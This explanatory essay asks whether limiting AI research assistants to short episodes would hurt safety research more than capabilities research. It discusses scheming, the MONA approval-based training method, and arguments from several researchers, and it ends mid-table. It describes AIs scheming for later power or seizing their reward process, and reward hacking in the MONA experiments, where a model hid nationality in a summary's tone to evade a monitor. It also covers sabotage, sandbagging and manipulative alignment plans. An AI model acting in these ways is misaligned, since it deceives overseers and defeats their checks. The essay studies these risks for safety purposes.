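# Limiting AI research assistants to short episodes: the cost to safety research and to capabilities research

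## What a short-episode limit is and why its cost to safety research matters

A short-episode limit is a rule that developers train and use AI research assistants only in runs, called episodes, that last from a few minutes to a few hours. When an episode ends, the AI keeps only what it wrote down, and the next episode starts from those notes. The rule guards against an AI behaving well during training and testing so that it can gain power for its own ends later. But research projects take weeks or months, and an assistant that has to stop after two hours will do some of that work more slowly, worse, or not at all. Developers want AI assistants both to make AI systems more capable and to make them safe. If the limit slows the safety work more, it could end up making AI less safe.

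### Scheming and long episodes

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to describe an AI that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Whatever an AI wants in the long run, it will probably be better placed to get it if its developers trust it and leave its goals alone. Many different long-run goals would therefore produce the same good behaviour in training, so that behaviour gives developers little evidence about which goal the AI has. Carlsmith's subjective estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% if developers use the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed model, somewhat better than humans and aware of its own situation, on varied real-world tasks with long horizons. He suggested training on shorter-horizon tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce that probability.

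Episode length matters because a schemer must have a goal that extends beyond the end of the episode, since otherwise it would have nothing to wait for. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training penalises the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Suppose a model learns to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. Training penalises it for leaving coins on the ground in minute nine but has no effect on what it does about minute eleven. The model could still come out of training with the goal of collecting coins for all time, because that goal may earn just as many coins in ten minutes as the narrower one.

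This means that no episode length rules out goals that reach past the episode, as Carlsmith says. Whether episodes last five minutes or a month, training never directly pushes a model towards such goals, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. He argues more tentatively that long episodes are still riskier. An AI's goals may be a tangle of habits and patterns of attention rather than a separate component. If so, a model trained on month-long episodes will have had far more practice at thinking about distant consequences, and scheming would be a smaller step for it. He also suspects that a model pushed to care about a whole year is more likely than a five-minute model to end up caring about the indefinite future, but he calls this intuition very hazy and does not know how to justify it.

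Another argument for short episodes seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of how goals form. If an episode lasts a month, even an AI that cares only about its reward within that episode has a month in which seizing control of the reward process could increase that reward. As episodes get longer, such an AI behaves more and more like a schemer.

All of this is argument rather than experimental evidence. Researchers who test for scheming do treat a long-term goal as a contributing factor. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, varies whether the agent has an objective beyond its immediate task, how much pressure it is under, what hints it gets and how closely it is monitored. But the testers give the agent its goal, so these tests don't show that long training episodes would produce one.

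### Forms the limit could take

The simplest form is a cap on training episodes, under which developers reward a model only for results that arrive within, say, an hour. Carlsmith argues that the period a developer calls an episode may not be the period that training actually pushes the model to care about. He describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent can, each day, either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and each day counts as a separate episode. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, kept the point. Some agents trained with Q-learning, another method, learned to pass the points on. Of the five whose results Carlsmith reprints, two did so almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores reward from future episodes. For the cap to work, a developer would have to check the details of the training process,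 and preferably run experiments on it too.

A separate rule could cap episodes in use, closing each working session after a few hours however the developer trained the model. Developers might want this cap because a model trained on short episodes can still become part of software that works towards a distant goal for weeks. Carlsmith expected developers to build long-horizon systems partly in this way, since waiting a year for each reward signal is impractical, and he thought such systems could behave like schemers without fitting his definition. He does not propose a time limit on sessions, but it is reasonable to infer that one would help, since an AI that stops every two hours has fewer chances to carry out a plan. It could still pass a plan to the next episode through its notes, so somebody would have to read them.

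Another approach leaves the clock alone and changes what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, each action gets credit for the reward it earns at once plus the rewards expected later:

credit for an action = immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

An AI can therefore learn to do something now because it will pay off ten steps on, including things its overseers would never have wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed dropping the later rewards and putting a person's judgement in their place. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the rule becomes:

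credit for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves the prospects of the whole task. The AI can still contribute to a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the AI takes it.

The experiments targeted reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, and it was scored on whether the program passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove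 the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, which a monitor looking for mentions of it would miss. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as was possible without that information. Reward hacking returned when the researchers based approval on playing the task forward with a frozen model and scoring the outcome, so the method depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. These language-model tests had two steps per episode, so they show that the mechanism works but very little about research tasks with hundreds of steps.

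MONA does not prevent bad behaviour that fits inside a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues write that, almost by definition, it also earns less reward than ordinary training. Their example is a move that baffled top players when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer judging it at the time would have had no reason to approve it. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. They also advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For research, this advice could matter more than any limit in hours, because it ties the size of a step to how much work a person can judge before the results come in.

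Farquhar and colleagues did not test whether their method, MONA, prevents scheming. Carlsmith makes that connection in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay that gives MONA as an example of how AIs could contribute to a long-term research aim while each works towards a short-term target. But MONA's approval comes close to rewarding a model for what an evaluator thinks will turn out well in the long run. In an earlier report, Carlsmith argued that this kind of reward is one way short episodes could instil long-term goals after all, possibly the wrong ones, since the evaluator cannot easily tell which long-term goal the reward is encouraging.

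A limit on episode length restricts how long one run lasts. It does not determine task length (how long the work would take a skilled person) or the reach of the AI's goals (how far in the future its intended results are).

The hope that short-horizon systems might be enough goes back at least to 2022, when the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the vast majority of AI's power would come from systems with only short-term goals. They wrote that software, bridge designs and scientific papers can be judged on their own merits, whereas the world is too chaotic for superior intelligence to add much to long-range strategy, so people with short-term AI assistants could compete with an AI that makes long-term plans. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong posting agreed that AI's advantage would probably lie in short, well-scoped decisions,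 but replied that training on a short-term score does not guarantee a short-term goal, because many long-term goals would lead a capable AI to score well and very few short-term ones would. This is the scheming argument again, and it is the main reason to doubt that a cap on training episodes would be sufficient by itself.

### The two fields and how people check their work

Safety research is meant to make AI systems safe, while capabilities research is meant to make them more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Capabilities engineering is the part of capabilities research that involves building and testing. Safety research here covers conceptual alignment work, interpretability and the design of safety evaluations. Conceptual alignment work is research on making AI goals match human intentions, where people must judge the results by argument because no experiment or proof can yet check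 them. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Designing a safety evaluation means deciding what a test should measure, building it, and checking that it measures what was intended.

These activities differ in how people find out whether the work succeeded, and Carlsmith sorts research on this basis. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, the main question is whether a crisp metric improved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text, and capabilities research is famous for having many such metrics. In normal science, such as biology or physics, the questions are fuzzier: whether an experiment was worth running, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering these because experiments and mathematics keep correcting them. In conceptual research, as in philosophy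 or futurism, people think and argue without either kind of correction, and no later result settles the question. The human record is much weaker there, and disagreements can last indefinitely.

Whether work belongs in the conceptual group depends on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's work on relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside the group because mathematics and observation could test it.

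Conceptual alignment work is conceptual more or less by definition. Carlsmith's examples include the proposal by Irving and colleagues to make AI safe through debate between AI systems, the analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risks of learned optimisation, and the writing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Much interpretability work is normal science, such as a study he cites by Lindsey and colleagues that traced circuits inside a model and then intervened on them to check the tracing. The design of safety evaluations seems to fall into both groups, though this is an inference from his scheme and not his own classification. An experiment can show whether a test catches a flaw that researchers planted in a model, but the choice of which flaws to worry about rests mostly on argument.

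Safety and capabilities research each include questions from more than one of the scheme's groups. Safety researchers have metrics to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks, and capabilities researchers need taste and judgement as well as benchmarks. Carlsmith argues that empirical alignment research has some advantages, since its experiments run at computer speed, unlike biology experiments, and often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Questions can also move between groups, as when models become capable enough for researchers to test ideas about deception that were once purely theoretical.

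Carlsmith made these distinctions to ask how well people can evaluate what AI researchers produce, not to discuss episode length. The link to a time limit is an inference. Roughly, work that yields a clear score within an hour fits in an hour-long episode and gives the developer something to reward, while work whose value emerges only from extended argument may do neither.

### Why an uneven cost would matter

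AI systems can speed up the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then speed it up further. Safe access to capable AI can speed up safety research in the same way. Carlsmith is most frightened by scenarios in which the capabilities feedback loop accelerates rapidly while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. He expects those people to run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to need little labour or someone deliberately holds capabilities back.

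A short-episode limit could slow both safety research and capabilities research. If it slowed them equally, neither would gain on the other. If it took most of the AI help away from safety researchers and left capabilities engineers with most of theirs, it would create a milder version of the situation Carlsmith fears, and the resulting AIs would be more powerful relative to anyone's understanding of them. The limit might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough scheming. A scheming assistant could sabotage safety research or quietly withhold its best work, so a slower but honest one may be better. Developers would also have a motive to drop a limit that slowed them down. Carlsmith considers it a fair concern that short-horizon methods may not compete with training long-horizon systems directly, and he thinks people might well train long-horizon systems anyway.

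How hard a field is to automate does not determine how much it would lose under the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI assistants without any limit make conceptual alignment work twice as fast and capabilities engineering ten times as fast, so that conceptual work is the harder to automate. Suppose also that the limit leaves the doubling intact, because the AI's help already came in short exchanges, but cuts the tenfold gain to fourfold, because much of it came from runs that lasted for days. Capabilities engineering then loses more. Other numbers would reverse the result. Most of the published argument is about which field AI could take over more easily, and that alone does not show which field the limit would hurt more.

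## The view that safety research would lose more

Some argue that a short-episode limit would hurt safety research more than capabilities research, partly because capabilities researchers have checks they can run between episodes and alignment researchers often don't. Splitting a long project into two-hour episodes works only if someone can check each episode's results before the next builds on them. Without that check, an AI might make a mistake in its third episode and write the result into its notes. In the fourth episode it would treat the result as settled, and by the twentieth nobody would remember that it began as a guess.

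An assistant might be asked to speed up the code that feeds text to a model in training. After two hours, engineers can test whether the code works and runs faster, so the next episode starts from a known position. They can also check the model's prediction error or its score on a benchmark. If the assistant is instead asked to define what it would mean for an AI to be honest about its own plans, a reviewer can read the definition it has after two hours and find it plausible, but any flaw may show only when someone tries to use it, perhaps thirty episodes later.

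Missing ideas are harder to catch than wrong ones. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave the example of asking an AI whether a paper lacks some key concept. A person can usually check whether a gap the AI names is real, but has nothing to check if the AI says the paper looks fine. Carlsmith replied that, so long as the AI isn't scheming, this seemed much like asking it for a new model architecture and then testing whether that makes training more efficient. He was looking for ways in which alignment would be harder than capabilities, not for difficulties that both fields share. His reply works for questions that an experiment can settle, which is what the exchange was about, but it is less reassuring for conceptual alignment work, where there is no experiment to run.

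Most of the writers whose arguments contribute to this case were discussing automation. Applying those arguments to episode length is an inference, and it is more plausible for some of them than for others.

### Why alignment lacks safe tests

Charlie Griffin explains the difference in checks in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues on the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Griffin says very little in it is new and the aim was to collect the points in one place. The note is about outcome-based feedback, where a researcher tries something, sees what happens and adjusts.

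The most informative feedback can also be the most dangerous. A drug company would learn the most by giving a new drug to patients straight away, but if the drug fails, patients may die. Testing in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what happens in a person. Researchers in any field have to settle somewhere between these extremes.

Griffin thinks the choice is fairly comfortable for capabilities. A company training an AI to be economically productive can use increasingly direct tests, at growing financial and legal risk, and an irresponsible company could probably learn something even from the riskiest ones. Vague tasks also become measurable over time. A document on company culture is hard to score, but the company can eventually look at its profits. Similarly, a research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good capabilities idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores.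 Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is safe, and adds that automated capabilities research may still be dangerous because it could produce a misaligned AI.

For alignment, by contrast, the direct test of an idea for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is to build one using the idea and see whether it turns against people. If the idea is bad, nobody gets the chance to adjust it. Griffin also distrusts indirect tests, such as rewarding an AI for work that human reviewers think is good alignment research, because an AI could become very good at impressing reviewers without getting better at alignment.

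A central question for Griffin is whether anyone can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. Some candidates already exist. For example, researchers can plant a flaw in a small model and see whether a method finds it. But a method that works on the small model could fail on a much more capable one, and testing for that would be dangerous. Griffin thinks that if the difference between the fields lasted while AI systems kept improving AI systems, automated alignment could fail even if alignment were solvable in principle.

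A footnote bears more directly on episode length than anything in the body of the note. A task can also be hard to learn because its rewards are sparse, meaning that the AI works for a long time and only occasionally finds out how it did. Griffin thinks this problem is "more symmetric" between alignment and capabilities. A short-episode limit changes how long an AI works before someone scores it, not how dangerous any test is. If late and rare feedback hinders both fields about equally, the limit acts on a difficulty they share, and the difference Griffin describes would exist with or without it.

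### The claim that alignment research needs long-term goals

Steven Byrnes goes further. Carlsmith's target was an AI that could do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes doubted that an AI could ever be that good if it couldn't pursue long-horizon goals, which take months or years to reach. He pointed out that one of the tasks is making sure that all the pieces come together into a coherent plan, and it is hard to see how an AI that works only on limited, short-term targets could do that. His comment also used an example that he works through in *Reward button alignment*, in which people reward an AI only for finished projects.

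In Byrnes's example, a person gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a button, which the AI badly wants pressed, if the person can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The person then waits another year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhanded. The person doesn't need to be able to judge the AI's work along the way, because the money is either there or not. Byrnes also doesn't think the AI would need practice on thousands of such projects, since people went to the moon without having trained on moon landings. He assumes that the AI cannot yet steal the button or manipulate the person, and he calls the scheme a terrible plan because the AI eventually could.

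If the person asks for a plan to align superintelligence, the arrangement fails much earlier. The person will press the button once they are convinced, so the AI will try to convince them. Alignment researchers already disagree about which plans are good, and outsiders find it very hard to tell who is right. Byrnes considers having two copies of the AI argue for and against a plan. He finds the idea more interesting than he used to, but he expects it to fail because both copies would want control of the button.

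On Byrnes's view, an AI without long-term goals isn't good enough to do alignment research, and an AI with them will do well at business and science but produce alignment plans that are merely persuasive. Others claim more broadly that any competent research requires some long-term goals, since a researcher who meets an unexpected obstacle has to know what the work is for to find a way round it. One answer is that an AI may need to be able to work towards whatever goal a project gives it, but not to carry a single goal into everything it does. The reply is that such an AI would be unstable, much as a person who refused free money every Tuesday would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change.

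Carlsmith's essay had left room for AIs that work only towards short-term targets. In his reply he accepted, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would have to make and pursue coherent long-term plans, since very little in the essay depended on their not doing so. But he thought an AI could assess whether a long-term plan is good without having a long-term goal, and could do it "over five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy".

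This seems right about assessment. A consultant can tell a company in an afternoon that its ten-year plan makes no sense, without caring what happens to the company in ten years. It is less clear that anyone working only in separate afternoons could draw up the plan, notice in the third month that it is failing, and work out which early assumption caused the failure. The two sides probably disagree mainly about whether good notes and a fresh reviewer can replace an assistant that stays with the project, and neither offered evidence on this.

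A short-episode limit is meant to keep the AI from having long-term goals, but according to Byrnes, an AI without such goals cannot do the best alignment work. If an AI can do that work under the limit, the limit may have failed.

But capabilities researchers face the same choice. An AI that cannot pursue distant goals will not turn $100,000 into $1 billion or run a year-long research programme on model architectures. Byrnes's contrast between the fields appears only when the AI can work for a year and be rewarded at the end, which the limit forbids. If he is right, such projects would help capabilities research a great deal and alignment research rather little, so capabilities research would lose more without them. Byrnes doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow.

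### Recovering from failure

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue, and later perhaps by world production of chips and electricity, but have only their own fallible judgement for alignment work. Alignment researchers may also be unable to recover from a failure and try again, as capabilities researchers almost always can. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might simply be easier to automate, as a matter of logic, and that no amount of work on automating alignment would remove this risk. Carlsmith basically agreed that this was very possible, and said he was very worried about the least cautious developers pushing ahead too early.

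Versions of this worry had already appeared in a 2023 exchange about OpenAI's plan to use AI assistants for alignment research. One critic argued that assistants capable of helping with alignment would also help with capabilities, and that companies would have strong incentives to use them that way. With several companies racing, the critic added, a mistake by just one could be fatal. A reader agreed that alignment was probably harder to automate than capabilities research, but questioned the hope that AI assistants might be uniquely good at finding new research paradigms. The reader said new paradigms are hard to evaluate, and probably harder still with humans out of the loop.

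The point about recovery does apply to episode length, though it concerns the damage a mistake does more than the speed of the work. If a handover between episodes loses an important caveat in capabilities research, the likely result is a wasted training run, which the team can repeat. If the lost caveat belonged to a safety case that a developer relied on to release a very powerful system, the developer might have no chance to correct the mistake. The same number of handover mistakes could therefore do more harm in safety research, even if the limit slowed both fields equally. This applies to a fairly small part of safety research, because most bad alignment papers, like bad papers in any field, waste people's time and are then corrected or forgotten.

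### From automation to episode length

David Africa tentatively suggests that well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work may be automated about six to twelve months later than empirical machine learning, but that lag does not show which field a time limit would slow more. The estimate is also in slight tension with the idea that everything depends on whether work can be checked, since mathematicians can check a proof.

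OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-running models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, which is some direct evidence that long runs are useful. It also reports that their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. Conceptual alignment work is among the most open-ended kinds of research, so it might benefit from long runs more than engineering does. But capabilities research has difficult, open-ended problems too. OpenAI's experience supports the view that research would lose something under a limit, but it doesn't settle whether safety or capabilities research would lose more.

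Byrnes comes closest to discussing a limit in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, about a scheme that he now identifies with MONA, the approval-based training method. The AI thinks unobserved in a sealed environment for up to five hours before proposing each step, and people audit only a sample of the proposals. The scheme therefore restricts what the AI is rewarded for much more than how long it works. Byrnes thought the loss of ability could be "potentially infinite", meaning that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He tied this judgement to his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he warned that it might not hold for systems like today's language models. The loss would affect any ambitious work, including capabilities research.

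Byrnes's description of the audits does suggest one way that short episodes could affect the two fields differently. Because people score each proposal before anyone tries it, training pushes the AI towards proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false where the auditors have no way to check. He considers this far less dangerous than an AI that learns to escape, and it probably is, but it could still ruin research. In capabilities work, the auditors would usually find out. They might approve an architecture in March, see disappointing benchmark results in May, and judge later proposals better as a result, even though those results never enter the AI's reward. Auditors of conceptual alignment work may approve bad steps for years without learning that they were bad.

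This seems to be the best argument that a short-episode limit, rather than automation in general, would hurt safety research more than capabilities research. The limit makes both fields depend on people's ability to judge unfinished work, and capabilities researchers have had far more practice making such judgments and finding out whether they were right.

The weakness of this view is that conceptual alignment researchers depend on human judgement anyway. Somebody has to read the AI's theory and decide whether to believe it, whether it arrives finished or in instalments. Safety research loses more here only if people judge an argument much less well in instalments than as a whole, and instalments could make judging harder or easier. A definition can look fine until the reader sees what it leads to, but a reviewer who checks one step at a time may catch an error that a polished final paper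 would hide. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in both versions and counting how many the reviewers find in each.

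## The view that capabilities research would lose more

The case that safety research would lose more depends on capabilities researchers getting a score soon after each piece of work. Rohin Shah, who leads the team working on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that they always will. He was commenting on a forum post that forecast the order in which AI would speed up different areas of research. Its author had scored task length as roughly neutral between safety and capabilities, but Shah thought it would be a much bigger problem for capabilities. He was discussing automation, so applying his argument to a short-episode limit is an inference.

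### Capability tests that take weeks

Almost all capabilities work aims to get more ability for a given cost, so researchers usually have to measure ability to know whether they have made progress. At present they can measure it with tasks that take minutes, or perhaps hours. Shah expects this to stop working once models do nearly all such tasks well.

Suppose a team has two versions of a model and wants to know whether a new training method has made one of them better. If both score 98% on a set of one-hour tasks, the team learns almost nothing. It needs tasks that the models sometimes fail, and for a model that can handle most week-long tasks, such tasks may take weeks. Shah thinks the team could then either run the long test anyway and work hard on making it faster, or find a proxy that is quick to measure and rises and falls with ability.

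He made two exceptions. Researchers who make training or inference (running a finished model) more efficient keep the model the same and try to lower its cost, so they don't need to measure its ability. Pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, already has a good proxy in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Most other capabilities work would have the problem, including the later stages of training and the software that turns a model into an agent. Another commenter was less confident about pre-training and expected the text for it to start running out in the early 2030s, which would leave pre-training without a good general proxy too.

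Shah had first put his point under task length, but on reflection he thought it belonged under the quality of feedback. The post had defined a task as a unit of work that nobody can usefully break down further, and a short-episode limit would clearly hurt a field made up of long tasks in that sense. But in the case Shah describes, a researcher may finish a change in an afternoon and then wait weeks to find out whether it helped.

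### Why safety research already uses short tests

Shah thinks many areas of alignment research could still make progress with tasks that take minutes or hours. One commenter asked whether this only meant that safety researchers had more easy gains left. Perhaps safety researchers can learn as much as capabilities researchers from watching a model work for two minutes, but capabilities researchers have already learned most of it.

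Shah replied that he meant something stronger, although he was reluctant to call safety work *inherently* shorter. A core question in safety is whether a well-behaved AI is aligned or scheming, and the natural test would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does. That test would take an extremely long time and was never an option anyway. Safety researchers have therefore always had to use proxies, many of which are much shorter. If their advantage came only from having easy gains left, it would shrink as they used up those gains. On Shah's account, it could last as long as the short proxies remain useful.

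Griffin starts from the same fact, that nobody can safely run the direct test, and concludes that alignment will be harder to automate. The two arguments are compatible, because Shah is mainly describing the speed of the work and Griffin is describing how far anyone should trust it. A field that relies on short proxies can do a lot of work quickly and still be unsure what the work has established.

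Shah also thinks the two fields differ less than his comments might suggest. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he said that ordinary alignment research looks "very, very, very similar" to capabilities research. By ordinary alignment research he meant finding what is going wrong in current models, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few, and trying to fix it with normal machine-learning methods. He expected the remaining differences between the fields to become relatively small by the time AIs can do automated research, if companies are willing to spend computing power on safety. Someone who agreed with him would expect both fields to lose roughly the same amount from a short-episode limit, unless the difference in feedback is large.

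### Alignment work that fits into short episodes

Carlsmith came closer to the question of episode length in 2023, when he asked whether developers need to train AIs towards long-term goals to get useful alignment work from them. He thought that in many cases they don't. His examples were writing research papers under human and AI supervision over fairly short periods, suggesting and running short experiments, looking for bugs in code, and doing short security tests and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He had in mind fields such as interpretability, monitoring AI systems and the general science of how neural networks learn. He left open whether developers could reward the AIs accurately enough for them to do these tasks well.

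Much of this list also applies to capabilities research. Capabilities engineers run short experiments and look for bugs too, and an AI can write a paper about a faster training method as easily as one about monitoring. The list gives reason to think that much safety research would survive a short-episode limit, but it doesn't show that safety research would survive better than capabilities research. Carlsmith also gave no figure for "short". A three-day experiment would probably count as short by his standards, but it would be too long for an assistant limited to two-hour episodes.

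Carlsmith then considered the view that making the world safe from AI will require some large, long-range task that only an AI pursuing long-term goals could carry out. He gave this view less weight than its best-known supporters do, and he used a toy example to explain why.

Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and you don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step each time circumstances change. The AI cares only about whether you reward the step it has just proposed, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If you can recognise a good next step that you could not have thought of yourself, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that lead towards the billion dollars. You could end up with a result that you could not have reached alone, even though the AI never cared about that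 result. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a series of separate agents, each concerned with a very short period.

In Byrnes's billion-dollar example, the person judges only the final result, whereas Carlsmith's person must judge every step and doesn't need the AI to care about that result. A short-episode limit would forbid Byrnes's arrangement but allow Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith's arrangement is close to MONA, the approval-based training method. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the transcript of the Wiblin interview, Shah explains MONA with a similar business example and adds that the AI can explain its plan, so that the overseer only has to check the explanation.

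He also guessed that, at current levels of ability, step-by-step approval would improve performance overall but require much more human input. Ordinary training on a long task gives the AI one score at the end, without showing which of its many actions earned it. An overseer who judges each step can tell the AI that its tests were excellent but its code used the wrong library. Shah said he was speculating, since the experiments on MONA had not examined this. If he is right, the change in training would hold back capabilities researchers less than people tend to assume, and the shortage would be of people who can judge individual steps.

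Carlsmith listed four reasons why someone might accept his example and still be pessimistic:

- The long-range tasks that safety requires may be too hard for people even to check. Carlsmith mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's favoured example, which is building controllable nanotechnology.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to make sure that they are only short-term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term AI into a dangerous long-term one, a worry that Carlsmith thinks is correct.
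- The method may not compete with training an AI directly on long-range goals.

Only the worry about checking gives a reason to expect different losses in the two fields, since the other three would apply in both. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that if people fail at checking, they will get plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover. That would be much less disastrous, but it would still ruin the research. The example assumes that the person can recognise a good step, and this assumption seems weakest in conceptual alignment work.

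### Whether a longer test needs a longer episode

Shah's argument is about the model that researchers are building, while a short-episode limit applies to the assistant that helps them build it. An assistant might spend an hour changing some training code, start a test that will take a week, and write down what it changed and what result it expects before the episode ends. A week later, a new episode begins with the notes and the result, and the assistant decides what to try next. The project would have waited a week for the test even if the assistant had been running the whole time. The limit adds one handover, which might take a few minutes and perhaps lose some detail that the notes left out.

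Shah doesn't discuss the assistant's own episodes, so this is an inference, but his argument seems much weaker when applied to the limit, and it may even support the opposite conclusion. If slow tests are the bottleneck in capabilities research, the assistants will spend much of their time with nothing to do, and stopping them every two hours will rarely delay anything. The limit would slow a field more if its assistants could usefully work for three days without a break.

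The limit could still affect long tests in other ways. A week-long test of a model is a week-long episode for that model. If developers want the model to become their next research assistant, a strict version of the rule might forbid the test, and would certainly forbid training the model on week-long tasks. An assistant might also need more than one episode to read the record of a week's work and find out why the model failed, although several assistants could divide the record.

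It is also unclear how long the tests would take, because people usually describe a task by how long it would take a skilled person. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI models can complete, warns that its "time horizon" is not the length of time an AI can work by itself, and that AIs are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster, varying with the model and the task. At five times human speed, for example, a model would finish a 40-hour task in 8 hours and a 160-hour task in 32. Faster thinking would help less on tasks where the model mostly waits, such as for a training run to finish.

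An 8-hour test breaks a two-hour limit but easily fits within a week-long one, so the effect on research depends heavily on how strict the limit is. Shah doesn't expect training on runs of a week or a month to produce long-term power-seeking by default. He thinks an AI trained that way would most naturally learn to get a high score by the end of the run, though he can't rule out that it would generalise to longer-term goals. A developer who shared his view might choose a limit of several days, and both fields would then lose much less.

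### Whether the short safety tests are good enough

Some recent evidence suggests that quick safety scores can indicate more than how well a model does on the benchmarks themselves. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce alignment failures, such as deception, in a model. They scored each method by how far it moved the model from its starting point towards a perfect result on safety benchmarks. On deception, the agents' methods improved the safety scores without making the model less capable. The best method also held up in a longer audit over many turns of conversation and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. If quick scores were worthless as proxies, the best method would probably have failed one of these further checks.

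But the further checks were proxies too, and proxies matter most for an AI that could succeed in taking over. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) says that people have to estimate the chance that such an AI is scheming by combining indirect evidence. Its abstract warns that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if the agents are honest, and that people could combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion. Short episodes could produce plenty of indirect evidence without helping anyone combine it.

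Shah is more hopeful because researchers can study many of the underlying problems in advance, such as how to oversee an AI that is better than they are at a task. He accepts that safety methods that work on AIs that could not take over will eventually have to work on AIs that could, and that an AI might behave well until it could take over. A short proxy is least informative about this kind of AI.

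OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that the safety proxies may not stay short either. After its evaluations missed the model's failures, OpenAI concluded that a useful evaluation should last as long as the model's runs in real use. If a developer plans to let a model work for two weeks at a time, some of its safety tests may also have to last two weeks, and safety researchers will face the same wait that Shah predicts for capabilities researchers.

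## The view that the difference lies within each field

The kinds of work within safety research and within capabilities research may differ from one another more than the two fields do. One safety researcher may need an assistant to run a well-defined analysis that takes an hour, while another spends a month on a single theoretical question. Capabilities research has a similar mixture. If most of the variation is within each field, a short-episode limit would badly hurt some parts of both fields and barely affect others. Two pieces of writing from early 2026 give this view some support, but both discuss automation, so applying them to episode length is an inference.

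### A forecast for ten research areas

Shah was commenting on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast that Jan Wehner, an AI governance researcher in London, published in January 2026. Wehner asked in what order AI would speed up progress in different areas of machine-learning research tenfold. He chose ten arbitrarily, and thought any factor from 2 to 30 would give roughly the same conclusions.

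He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A high score means that AI could speed the area up more easily. The factors and their weights were:

- feedback quality, meaning how clearly researchers can tell success from failure (2.5)
- whether progress waits mainly for labour or for computing power (2.5)
- how far the work consists of engineering and not new insight (1.5)
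- task length (1.0)
- how much AI companies want to automate the area (0.5)
- how little scheming AIs could hold the work back (0.4)
- how much existing research an AI could learn from (0.2)

An area's final score is the weighted average. Wehner based his own ratings on papers he skimmed and AI-written reports on the day-to-day work in each area. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and combined them with his, giving his own ratings five times the weight of each AI system's.

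Task length is the factor most relevant to episode limits, because Wehner's tasks are units that cannot usefully be split. He gives shorter tasks higher scores because he expects AI to automate them sooner. The scores are not in hours, though, so a score of 7.62 could mean tasks of half an hour or half a day.

| Research area | Field | Task length (higher = shorter tasks) | Feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|
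| Interpretability | Safety | 7.62 | 3.88 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 7.62 | 3.62 |
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| AI control | Safety | 6.25 | 4.38 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.12 | 6.00 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 6.12 | 9.12 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 5.00 | 7.38 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.00 | 3.88 |
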